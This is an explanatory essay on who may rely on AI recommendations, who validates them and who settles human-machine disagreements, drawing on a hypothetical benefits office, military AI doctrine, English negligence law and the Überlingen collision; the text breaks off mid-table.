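# Who may rely on AI outputs, who validates them, and who settles disagreements between machine and human judgment

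## The three questions an AI recommendation raises

Banks, hospitals, courts, armies and public agencies use artificial intelligence to advise on decisions that people still formally make, such as whether to lend, how to treat a patient, whether to grant parole, what to strike and whom to pay. A recommendation is an AI output that proposes such a decision, or a fact on which the decision will rest. An organisation that uses recommendations must decide who may act on them, who establishes that they can be trusted, and who has the final say when a person and the machine disagree. Doctrine is an institution's authoritative general guidance on how its members should act or, for courts, the settled principles by which they judge conduct. It mostly leaves these roles undefined. Organisations therefore have to define them through workforce design, which means deciding which posts exist, what each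 may and must do, and what training, time and authority each has.

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. A model processes each application with its income records and recommends approval or refusal. An officer reads the recommendation and decides the claim, and the decision takes effect when a supervisor signs the letter. A new officer could not learn from this procedure whether she may refuse a claim simply because the model recommended refusal, whether anyone has tested the model on this office's claimants, or what happens when the model recommends refusing a claim that she would approve.

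### Reliance, validation and adjudication

A reliance right is permission for a named role to act on an AI output, for stated purposes and under stated conditions. The office could allow officers to approve a claim based on a recommendation but require them to work through the whole file before refusing one. It could also withhold the right from trainees, or suspend it where income records contradict the declared income. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an automated welfare system should hand that sort of case to a person.

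System validation means establishing, before use and after changes, that an AI system performs well enough for its purpose where the organisation uses it. The office would run the model on closed claims with known correct outcomes, count the errors, check which claimants they affect, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model or the benefit rules change. In an output check, a person examines a single output before anyone acts on it. For example, an officer might compare the payslips in a file with the income figure behind the recommendation.

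Organisations can easily substitute checking individual outputs for validating the model, or the reverse. Officers who check outputs will correct some files, but because they see claims one at a time, they cannot reliably tell how often the model errs or whether its errors cluster in a group such as the self-employed. Validation can estimate the error rate and find such clusters, but it cannot identify which of today's claims the model got wrong. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes, and that flawed systems often produce subtle errors that even well-trained users may miss.

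Adjudication is the procedure for deciding a case when a person and the machine disagree, and the arbiter is the person, panel or system that carries it out. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) uses "arbiter" differently, for an AI system that makes the decision itself and leaves a worker to explain it. An override is a person's decision to depart from the machine's recommendation. The final say is the power to determine what happens in a case, whatever the other party recommends. An officer who decides to pay a claim that the model marked for refusal has overridden the model, but does not have the final say if a supervisor may decline to approve the payment.

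One way to avoid adjudication is to assume that the person is right. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2022) criticised AI regulations for implying this, and argued that in many cases no objectively right decision exists. Whether a claimant has made a reasonable effort to find work is one such case, and the officer and the model may disagree about it without either having made a verifiable error. The office needs a procedure for these claims. It could let the officer's view prevail, but it would have to choose that rule rather than assume the officer is right.

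These are roles, and one person can hold several. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, makes the same point about users and overseers. In a small office, the manager who tested the model, decides claims with it and settles her own doubts holds all three roles. In a larger office, the supervisor who signs 1,000 letters a month may hold none, because she never sees the recommendations, a head-office unit tested the model, and a review panel settles disputes. The drawback of combining roles, according to Baum and Laux (2026) in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, is that a person who must act for a process to run is part of that process and lacks the distance to oversee it well. They accept that sometimes nobody else is available, and suggest that an independent reviewer then look at patterns across many cases.

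### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied cases like the supervisor's signature among people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. The person whose name is on the office's decision has formal authority, but real authority belongs to whoever's judgment determines it.

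A superior who can always reverse a subordinate's proposal may still have little control over the decision. If she knows far less about the proposal than he does and their aims roughly agree, she does better to approve it than to pick an alternative blind. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and describe it as a rational response to ignorance. Overload and urgency make it more common because they leave the superior less time to learn. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it.

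Their model puts this in a formula. The superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. B is her gain from the option she would pick if informed, and α, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the fraction of B she can expect when his preferred option goes through instead. Learning costs her g(E). Her expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases she actually decides, and the middle term covers those he decides even though she keeps the right to.

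If the benefits model takes the subordinate's place, e is 1, because the model produces a recommendation on every claim. Suppose the officer has time to form her own view on 200 of the 1,000 claims. E is then 0.2, and the model has real authority over the other 800. If the supervisor studies 50 files before signing, picked without regard to which ones the officer studied, about 40 of them will be among those 800. The officer and supervisor will then have formally approved about 760 claims a month that neither of them has judged.

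The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as a better career or an easier project, and a benefits model does not. In their paper, α measures how well the subordinate's preferred option serves his superior. The benefits model's recommendations fail to serve the office's aims when it makes errors, or when its developers trained it to predict something other than entitlement. For the office, α is roughly what system validation tries to estimate, and the 760 unexamined claims depend on it entirely. Aghion and Tirole's other main concern is that a subordinate shows less initiative when a superior may overrule him. This does not apply to the software, but it may well apply to an officer whose supervisor keeps reversing her decisions.

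Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules. An office that requires a written justification for every override, but none for agreement, gives the model more real authority without changing anyone's formal powers. The same technology can support different arrangements. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, sketches two manufacturers with the same AI tools. In one, supervisors decide whether to act on recommendations and send instructions down, while in the other, frontline operators may follow or override recommendations themselves.

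Blame tends to fall on the person whose name is on the decision. Lee and colleagues separate authority (who issues the decision) from accountability (who must justify it or bear its consequences). They use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain answerable for outcomes that a system now determines. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of "scapegoating" people for failures that are often outside their control.

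### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Lawmakers and companies often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define this as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They deliberately chose a definition that does not require the person to be effective, because it matches how lawmakers tend to think. Under this definition, both an officer who studies every file and one who clicks "accept" 1,000 times are in the loop.

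Some of the vagueness comes from the phrase's origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses help train the model further. The benefits office could mean any of these, and its officer would need different things for each. She would need time and information to prevent harm, and the power to withhold consent if her job is to authorise actions. If her answers are used for training, she might need only a button that records them.

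Baum and Laux try to define the term more precisely. They consider a person in the loop only if no decision can be issued without her contribution, which makes her a "gate". She is on the loop if decisions are issued by default but she can stop or change them, which makes her a "switch". A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine, so the officer and the supervisor are both gates. If the office let refusals go out automatically after two days unless an officer objected, the officer would become a switch, even if her screen looked the same. The model's recommendation would then take effect if she did nothing, whereas under mandatory sign-off the claim waits for her.

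Crootof and colleagues would count the officer as in the loop under either arrangement, so whether she is in the loop can depend on which of two careful definitions is used. It can also be unclear where the loop begins and ends. In their example, nobody operates a lift if the task is to move the car to a requested floor, but the passenger does if the task includes choosing the floor. By the same reasoning, no one is in the loop that produces the office's recommendation, while two people are in the loop that produces its letter.

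Even with the position fixed, the job remains open. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do, and list nine possibilities:

- correcting the system's errors
- acting as a backstop when it fails
- giving reasons for decisions
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- carrying liability
- standing as proof that someone did something
- slowing the process down
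- preserving a job
- linking the system to its users

An officer who is there to correct errors has to open files. One who is there to protect claimants' dignity may have to meet the claimants, and one who is there to carry liability need only be identifiable. The phrase fits all three but does not establish what each may act on, must check or can refuse, so the organisation has to specify that. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a technical design for running AI agents, acknowledges that an enterprise must define who can approve what, what evidence they see and how appeals work, because software architecture cannot create accountability that nobody assigned.

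### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online text of the human-oversight provision in the EU's AI Act, describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, and singles out systems that supply recommendations for people to decide on. According to the EDPS, it can arise because a recommendation frames the choice before the person has considered it, or because someone who feels unqualified to challenge a complex calculation defers to its apparent expertise. For example, an officer who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen may read the file looking for grounds to refuse.

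The opposite failing is to distrust the output more than the evidence warrants, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. An officer who saw the model get one claim wrong in March and has ignored it since may be missing good advice on hundreds of other claims.

Whether someone shows either failing depends on the evidence, so a manager cannot detect it just by counting agreements. An officer who accepts 990 of 1,000 recommendations may be showing automation bias if the model is often wrong, but she may be using good judgment if it is nearly always right. Her manager cannot tell which without knowing how well the model performs on different kinds of claim.

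### How the answers depend on one another

The right to rely on a model's output therefore depends on validation. The office has no sound basis for letting officers approve single-earner households on the model's recommendation unless someone has tested the model on such households. The tester also needs to know how officers will use the output. A model good enough to sort claims into a fast queue and a slow one may not be good enough to refuse claims, so a model can pass a test that ignores its intended use and still be unfit for that use.

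Overrides similarly depend on adjudication. Article 14, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Suppose the officer uses such a power to pay a claim that the model marked for refusal, and the supervisor notices the mismatch and will not sign. If the office has not named an arbiter, the claim waits until one of them gives way. The officer will probably give way first, because she has a queue waiting and the supervisor writes her appraisal.

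Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override its classifications, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. Managers who prohibited overrides had in effect settled every disagreement in advance in the algorithm's favour.

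An arbiter also needs the validation results. Without knowing how the model performs on self-employed claimants, she can go only by the file and the rank of the people arguing. Her rulings can inform the next round of testing if they reach the people who do it. If officers keep winning disputes over self-employed claimants, the office has grounds to retest the model on those claims and to suspend the right to rely on it for them in the meantime.

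## Why doctrine does not settle who does what

In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, published a scenario in which a commander has no agreed answer to any of the three questions. At 2.47 a.m. a coalition partner's AI model recommends a target with a stated confidence of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The partner's intelligence staff spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has never met them. An Australian legal officer on one radio has thirty seconds to advise, and the partner's legal officer is on another. The commander's training does not cover this situation, so the commander improvises, asking the Australian lawyer "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" and putting a question to the partner's intelligence staff before authorising the strike. The strike goes as planned, and the commander thinks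 about the decision for six months afterwards.

The law of armed conflict applies throughout, so the commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. The Cove criticises published Australian doctrine for not settling how to apply those duties to a machine's recommendation. The commander has no reliance right specifying when a partner's output is good enough to act on, and did not review the model that produced it. If the two legal officers had disagreed, the commander would have been the only arbiter in the scenario and would have had little time to decide. The confidence score does not settle whether to rely on the output. A score of 0.94 has a definite meaning only if someone has checked that recommendations with that score are right 94 times in 100, and even then the commander can expect six bad ones in every hundred.

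### What four military texts assign

The forces in such a headquarters may work under different texts. The American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The British text is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The Australian text is the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which the department summarises on its web page *Artificial intelligence*. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021.

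| Text | Wording on human involvement | What it settles about roles |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Names the officials who approve certain autonomous weapons, and leaves operating procedures to the armed services |
| UK Ministry of Defence, November 2024 | "meaningful human control exercised through context-appropriate human involvement" | Requires each major organisation to appoint a senior officer for AI, who must create the other roles |
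| NATO, 2021, revised 2024, as quoted by The Cove | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Requires "clear human responsibility", with no post attached in the quoted wording |
| Australia, March 2026, as summarised by the Australian Department of Defence | "underpinned by individual accountability" | Sets principles but, according to The Cove, does not yet define the operational standard |

The American standard depends on the word "appropriate". The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate". The standard is also a design requirement under which developers must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care". Neither requirement establishes how much checking is enough, or what a commander should do when a lawyer doubts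 the machine.

The directive may not apply to the recommendation in The Cove's scenario, because it covers only weapon systems. It covers software inside a weapon that points out potential targets to an operator, since the department counts such functions as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It probably does not cover a stand-alone program that compiles target recommendations for a headquarters, although such a program may have just as much influence on where the strike lands.

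The British directive has a wider scope and covers decision-support software, including tools that propose courses of action or plan logistics. The ministry writes that "it is not possible to be prescriptive" about roles because its organisations develop, buy and use AI in such different ways. Each organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer therefore has to define them. For every agreed context of use, someone must set out where human involvement occurs and who is ultimately accountable. A British commander in the scenario should thus be able to find out who answers for the system. The same document might not explain what to do in a disagreement, since that would depend on who wrote it.

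The directive also uses "must" for obligations and "should" for good practice. Where an AI system gives "advice" to an operator, the ministry writes that its organisations "should" identify alternative sources of information and where they come from. The commander needs a second source to test the recommendation, but the directive does not guarantee one. The ministry promised a second part with more detail on the senior officers' responsibilities. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a defence AI ethics tool, that part is not public, so the ministry may have assigned roles more fully there than in the published text.

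NATO's wording closely follows a principle that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, under which its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" while remaining responsible for AI. NATO's formula would therefore give an American officer little more precise instruction. The Cove describes the American, British and NATO formulas as closely related. They share a basis in the law of armed conflict but differ in the procedures, training and auditing that each implies.

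Those differences matter to the Australian commander because, according to The Cove, Australians deployed with partners in practice follow whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. The ally that supplied the software then settles a question that Australian doctrine left open. The Cove opposes Australia adopting "meaningful human control" as a stand-alone standard, although 42 states endorsed that phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. A different phrase would not by itself have helped the commander at 2.47 a.m.

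### How far the limits of doctrine explain the gap

These texts do assign some duties to named posts, so the common explanation for such gaps, that doctrine states a standard without naming a post, is only partly true. Three senior American officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and three must do so again before fielding. In Britain, UK Defence Journal reports that every major organisation in the ministry has appointed its Responsible AI Senior Officer. But these officials mostly act before anyone uses the system or oversee it from a distance, and they do not decide whether to accept a particular recommendation.

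Even the approval process has been unclear about who does what. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for clarity about which person or agency decides whether an American weapon needs senior review. It also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review process created in 2012. The 2023 directive partly answers the question. Military departments must submit any weapon that requires approval, a working group advises them on request, and acquisition rules must require a written record when a weapon counts as exempt. The directive therefore appears to let the organisation that wants the weapon make the first judgment about whether it needs review.

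Another explanation is that doctrine addresses types of situation, while an AI system's reliability varies by task and by version. Both governments have tried to deal with this. The American directive requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets change enough to fall outside the original approval. The British directive warns that AI cannot be expected to work reliably outside the operating context for which it was designed. It also requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it. But it provides no scale for measuring either, and it leaves the people who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

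These provisions can prompt a new test, but a user cannot learn from them what changed. Suppose the partner updated its model last week, and the new version identifies vehicles better but people on foot worse. Before the next recommendation, the commander would need a reliance right that distinguished between the two kinds of target. The Cove reports that legal scholars are still debating whether an update should trigger a new legal review of decision-support software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but its application to a retrained model is unsettled.

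Doctrine also changes more slowly than software. The US Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012. A change in May 2017 only updated organisational titles and references, and the first major update came in January 2023, just over ten years after the original (discussed in Scharre, 2023). NATO took less than three years to revise its text. The UK Ministry of Defence promises to review its November 2024 directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. In 2025 the ministry still described that directive as its principal policy framework for AI.

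Even two years is a long time for a policy that depends on a particular model. The Cove cites the dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which supplied it with AI models. The government terminated Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026. A court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic an emergency stay. In less than six weeks, a unit using such a supplier could have lost its model and then been unsure whether it would get it back.

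Some instructions, however, remain valid when the model changes. A rule that the duty legal adviser settles disputes can survive any number of updates, unlike permission to act on recommendations above a certain confidence score, because a new version may score its recommendations differently. An organisation can therefore put stable assignments of authority in its doctrine and keep permissions that depend on performance in a document that it can change within days. The slowness of doctrine explains why these texts lack performance-based permissions, but it is a poor reason for leaving out assignments of authority.

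Finally, doctrine cannot supply trained people or time. The American directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, which gives the services a reason to pay for training but does not supply instructors. The British ministry calls its own directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* records a warning to the ministry's ethics advisers that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must cover training, skills and technical assurance.

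The Cove's own proposals run into the same limit. Its suggested unit procedures include a script of five questions for the legal officer. With thirty seconds to advise, that officer would have six seconds for each question, including one about where the recommendation's data came from. Doctrine cannot lengthen the ninety seconds, but it can determine what happens when they run out. It could require the commander to let the opportunity pass unless someone has verified the target independently. The Cove reminds its readers that they can say no, and with a written default, a commander who did so would be following procedure.

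### Negligence law and the doctor who disagrees

Courts have long experience of deciding whether professionals acted properly. In English law, a doctor is negligent if her conduct falls below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and a patient who sues must prove both that failure and that it caused harm. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is protected if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis, so doctors cannot defend a bad practice merely by showing that others follow it.

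Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, asks whether a doctor breaches this standard by declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average physician. She concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. But she cites Froomkin and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably better than people.

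These positions differ mainly on how much an average can prove about one decision. Berz cites a study in which groups of AI models diagnosed written cases more accurately than 85 per cent of doctors. The doctor in court may be among the other 15 per cent, and her patient may belong to a group on which the model performs badly. In Berz's view, anyone claiming that the doctor should have deferred has to show that the machine's superiority was decisive for this doctor and this patient, which will rarely be possible. Berz also objects that a general duty to defer to the models could be unfair, because it could improve results overall while patients with rare conditions, or from groups underrepresented in the training data, bore more of the errors.

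This argument is strong against a rule of always following whichever judgment is better on average. It is a weaker defence of an individual doctor's confidence, because she may be in the worse-performing majority without knowing it. A hospital that had compared its own doctors with the model on its own patients could decide better than either the doctor or the court.

Berz does think a duty could develop. The hospital would need to be using the tool lawfully and for a suitable patient, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, would need to have endorsed it. The doctor would also need to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced its recommendation. Even then, departing from the recommendation would not automatically be negligent. Unease alone would not justify it, so the doctor would have to give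 a reason based on evidence, such as a mismatch between the patient and the people whose data trained the model.

Following the machine can be negligent too. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. NICE's endorsement of the tool would initially count in the doctor's favour, but she could still be liable if she used the tool outside its intended scope or ignored signs that contradicted its result. A doctor therefore cannot protect herself by always deferring to the tool or never deferring to it. She has to judge each disagreement, and a court may later examine that judgment if the patient is harmed.

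Negligence law gives some guidance in advance, through earlier cases and the weight judges give to clinical guidelines. But under *Bolam* the court looks to what responsible doctors already accept, so it has little established practice to consult where the profession has not settled how to handle a disagreement with an AI system. Courts may therefore base their definition of the roles on what hospitals already do, which is a reason for hospitals not to wait for them. Berz herself argues that disagreements with AI systems need a structured procedure, and assigns much of the work of endorsing and explaining these systems to institutions rather than individual doctors.

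The economic version of the negligence test has the same dependence on outside information. The American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a comparison between the burden of a precaution, B, and the expected loss it would prevent, which is the probability of harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. The precaution is justified when:

B < P × L

Berz notes that this formula is not part of English law but makes explicit a balance that English courts strike without numbers. The benefits office can use the same arithmetic. Suppose that fully checking a recommended refusal takes £20 of an officer's time, and that a wrongful refusal costs the claimant £500. Checking is worthwhile when more than 4 per cent of recommended refusals are wrong. If the overall error rate is 3 per cent, the expected loss per refusal is £15 and the officer may reasonably skip the check. But if the rate among self-employed claimants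 is 10 per cent, their expected loss is £50 and she should check their refusals. An office that knows only the overall rate will wrongly skip those checks. An office that has not validated the model cannot do the calculation, which is close to Berz's objection to using the formula on opaque medical systems.

When information is missing, courts can draw conclusions against the party that should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to make mandatory noise assessments, so the court treated the employee's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, however, the court declined to draw such an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to preserve it. Berz expects similar reasoning to apply to AI outputs. This gives hospitals an incentive to document disagreements, but they still have to determine who should decide them.

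### Laws that add a person without a job

Legislators can act before anyone suffers harm, and many have done so by requiring human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that more than forty government policies in the United States require humans to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. They find that the law leaves the person's role undefined and tends to ignore her needs, her limitations, and how working with a machine will change her behaviour.

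Crootof and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator who reads such a list may assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. They object that the combination brings faults of its own, such as information lost between the screen and the user, or a badly timed transfer of control.

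Self-driving cars illustrate the danger. Software follows the curve of a motorway well but handles unidentified debris badly, so a regulator might require it to return control to the driver when debris appears. The driver then has to understand the situation and react just when delay is most dangerous. US safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, which left the driver with the final say but too little time to use it. Crootof and colleagues add that liability law may encourage such transfers, because the driver is then more likely than the manufacturer to bear the blame.

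Regulation can also create a human role for reasons that have little to do with the quality of decisions. According to Crootof and colleagues, makers of software that supports doctors can avoid costly regulatory procedures by designing it so that a doctor remains involved. The doctor's presence reduces the maker's regulatory burden whether or not she has time to examine the output. A hospital that buys the product should not assume that the law specifies what she is supposed to do.

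Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the person's purpose and then regulate the person and machine as one system. If a driver is there to correct the car's errors, for example, the rules could require the car to alert her early enough that she can assess the road before taking control. Such rules come much closer to defining a role than merely requiring a human driver does, because they specify what she must do and what she needs in order to do it.

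### The case for leaving the wording open

Standards are often broad on purpose, and for good reasons. The British ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The same targeting tool might be acceptable with one set of controls but not another. The ministry also calls its catalogue of AI techniques "deliberately vague and incomplete", because trying to make it complete would risk excluding future developments. That remark concerns the technologies the directive covers, but similar reasoning applies to roles, since a detailed list of posts written for one kind of software could obstruct sensible arrangements for the next.

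Detailed doctrine is also hard to write and to agree on. The Cove article proposes that Australia publish a matrix of standards covering five phases of targeting, three tempos of operation and three roles for the AI system. That would require doctrine for 45 cells, and more if the matrix also accounted for the type of target or the version of the model. The article does not propose what any cell should contain. It also acknowledges that its recommended procedures are more precise than Australia's current diplomatic position comfortably allows. Allies can agree on "appropriate" human judgment more easily than on the rank of the officer who must exercise it.

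Berz defends discretion in medicine for a different reason. Doctors have to fit a recommendation to a patient's history, test results and wishes, and a rigid instruction to follow the machine would prevent that. Officers deciding some benefits claims need discretion for the same reason. An officer who knows that a claimant missed an interview because the office sent the letter to an old address needs to be able to depart from a model that counted only the absence.

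These are good reasons not to put every role in a national policy, but they do not justify leaving roles undefined at every level. The American directive delegates procedures to the armed services, and the British one delegates roles to named senior officers. Both approaches can work if the people lower down work out the details. In The Cove's scenario, nobody has, so one commander has ninety seconds to invent a procedure that the policy left headquarters free to design in advance. Leaders can check whether their own organisation has the same gap by asking the people who receive recommendations who would settle a disagreement tonight.

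### A rule for pilots after Überlingen

In aviation, a precise rule can settle one kind of disagreement between person and machine. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany, under air traffic control from Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

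The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

In its 2004 report, Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation listed among the immediate causes the controller's late action and the Tupolev crew's decision to continue descending against the TCAS instruction. It also found that the doctrine for TCAS, set out in international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures, was incomplete and partly contradictory. It did not give every crew the same clear rule on whether TCAS or the controller took precedence, so two trained crews could respond to the same emergency with different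 understandings of which to obey.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, later made the order of precedence explicit. A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction to climb or descend must follow it even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule gives the machine precedence over the controller but leaves the pilot responsible for recognising the exception. Crews also need training to follow the rule, because they have only seconds to act and may have to disobey a person they normally obey.

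Such a rule is possible because the conflict is always of the same kind and both crews want the same measurable result, distance between the aircraft. The machines have also coordinated their instructions, while the controller may not know what either crew has received. A pilot who follows their own judgment instead can therefore defeat a manoeuvre that would have worked if both crews had complied. A commander deciding whether a strike would cause disproportionate civilian harm has no comparable measure, and no second machine depends on that decision to act safely.

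The benefits office has disputes of each type. If the officer's and the model's totals for twelve monthly payments differ, the office can apply a rule that the calculation takes precedence unless records are missing or duplicated. If the dispute is about whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to find work, the office must decide what counts as reasonable before it can write such a rule.

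## Comparing the person with the machine before giving either the final say

The benefits office can compare an officer's accuracy with the model's only on claims where someone can establish the correct answer, such as a total of monthly payments. On claims about whether a person made a reasonable effort to find work, a score would mainly measure agreement with whoever marked the test. The office therefore has to separate these two kinds of decision before it can use any comparison.

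### Sorting the decisions

Debevoise & Plimpton set out several ways of dividing authority between person and machine, and tie each to features of the decision, such as how quickly it must be made, whether it can be reversed, and how easily it can be checked. A bank has seconds to decide whether a card purchase is fraudulent, so its software can block the card and leave a person to unblock it. This arrangement also depends on the fact that a blocked card rarely does lasting damage and a person can quickly find out whether the purchase was genuine.

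The firm would give the machine the final say when delay is dangerous and a mistaken intervention does little harm. Its examples include security software that stops an employee from emailing an infected attachment and a delivery truck that pulls over when its driver falls asleep. It would leave the decision to a person when many intangible factors matter and the people affected expect a human to decide, as with job interviews and college admissions.

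The office's decisions differ in the same ways. If the model flags a payment as a duplicate, an officer can check the ledger in a minute and release the money the next day. A refusal may take an hour to check, and a successful appeal four months later does not undo an eviction. Errors are also harder to reverse when nobody has a reason to reopen the case. Claimants may complain about underpayments but never mention overpayments.

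The office should also ask what the officer knows that is missing from the model's data. For example, she may have heard on the phone that a claimant's employer has closed. Economists call this private information, and it is the usual argument for giving a less accurate person the final say. It helps only if it is relevant to the claim and she gives it the right weight.

### Who is right when the two disagree

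The final say matters only when the officer and the model disagree, so the office needs to know who tends to be right on those claims. Let h be the officer's accuracy and m the model's, and suppose every claim ends in approval or refusal. The two then disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

If their errors are independent, the officer is no more likely to err on a claim that the model gets wrong than on any other. The model alone is then right with probability m(1 − h), and the officer alone with probability h(1 − m). The model is right in this share of disagreements:

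m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

Suppose the officer is right on 85 per cent of claims and the model on 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 claims, only the model is right on 135 (0.90 × 0.15 × 1,000), and only the officer is right on 85 (0.85 × 0.10 × 1,000). They therefore disagree on 220 claims, and the model is right on 61 per cent of those.

In practice, the officer and the model will make some of the same errors because they work from many of the same records. If an employer reports the wrong salary, both may refuse a valid claim. Suppose both are wrong in 50 claims, the officer alone is wrong in another 100, and the model alone is wrong in another 50. They then disagree on 150 claims, and the model is right in two-thirds of them.

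| Outcome per 1,000 claims | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 800 |
| Only the model right | 135 | 100 |
| Only the officer right | 85 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 50 |

The model's lead is 50 claims in both columns. The amount of overlap doesn't affect it, because it equals the difference in accuracy, (m − h) × 1,000. Shared errors leave fewer disagreements, so the same lead becomes a larger share of them. They also leave more mistakes that can't be caught, because the person and the model agree when both are wrong, and even a perfect arbiter would never see those 50 claims.

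On these figures, the office decides 850 claims correctly if the officer always prevails and 900 if the model does. It can do better by letting the officer prevail on some kinds of claim and the model on others. Suppose 200 of the claimants are self-employed, and the model is right on 70 per cent of their claims and 95 per cent of the rest, while the officer is right on 85 per cent of both. Their overall accuracies are unchanged, and if their errors are independent, they still disagree on 220 claims. The officer is right in 51 of the 72 disagreements about self-employed claimants but only 34 of the other 148. If she prevails for the self-employed and the model prevails for everyone else, the office decides 930 claims correctly.

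To get a fair value for h, the office has to test the officer on claims she decides without seeing the recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice may be blamed more if it goes wrong. An officer who has already seen "refuse" may go along with the model for the same reason, and the office would then mistake her caution for a shared opinion.

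### When one kind of error costs more

Counting correct decisions treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 claims are valid, and that the officer and the model are each as accurate on valid claims as on invalid ones. If their errors are independent, the 220 disagreements divide as follows.

| Disagreement | Claims | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
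| Model would refuse, officer would approve | 105 | 51 | 54 |
| Model would approve, officer would refuse | 115 | 81 | 34 |

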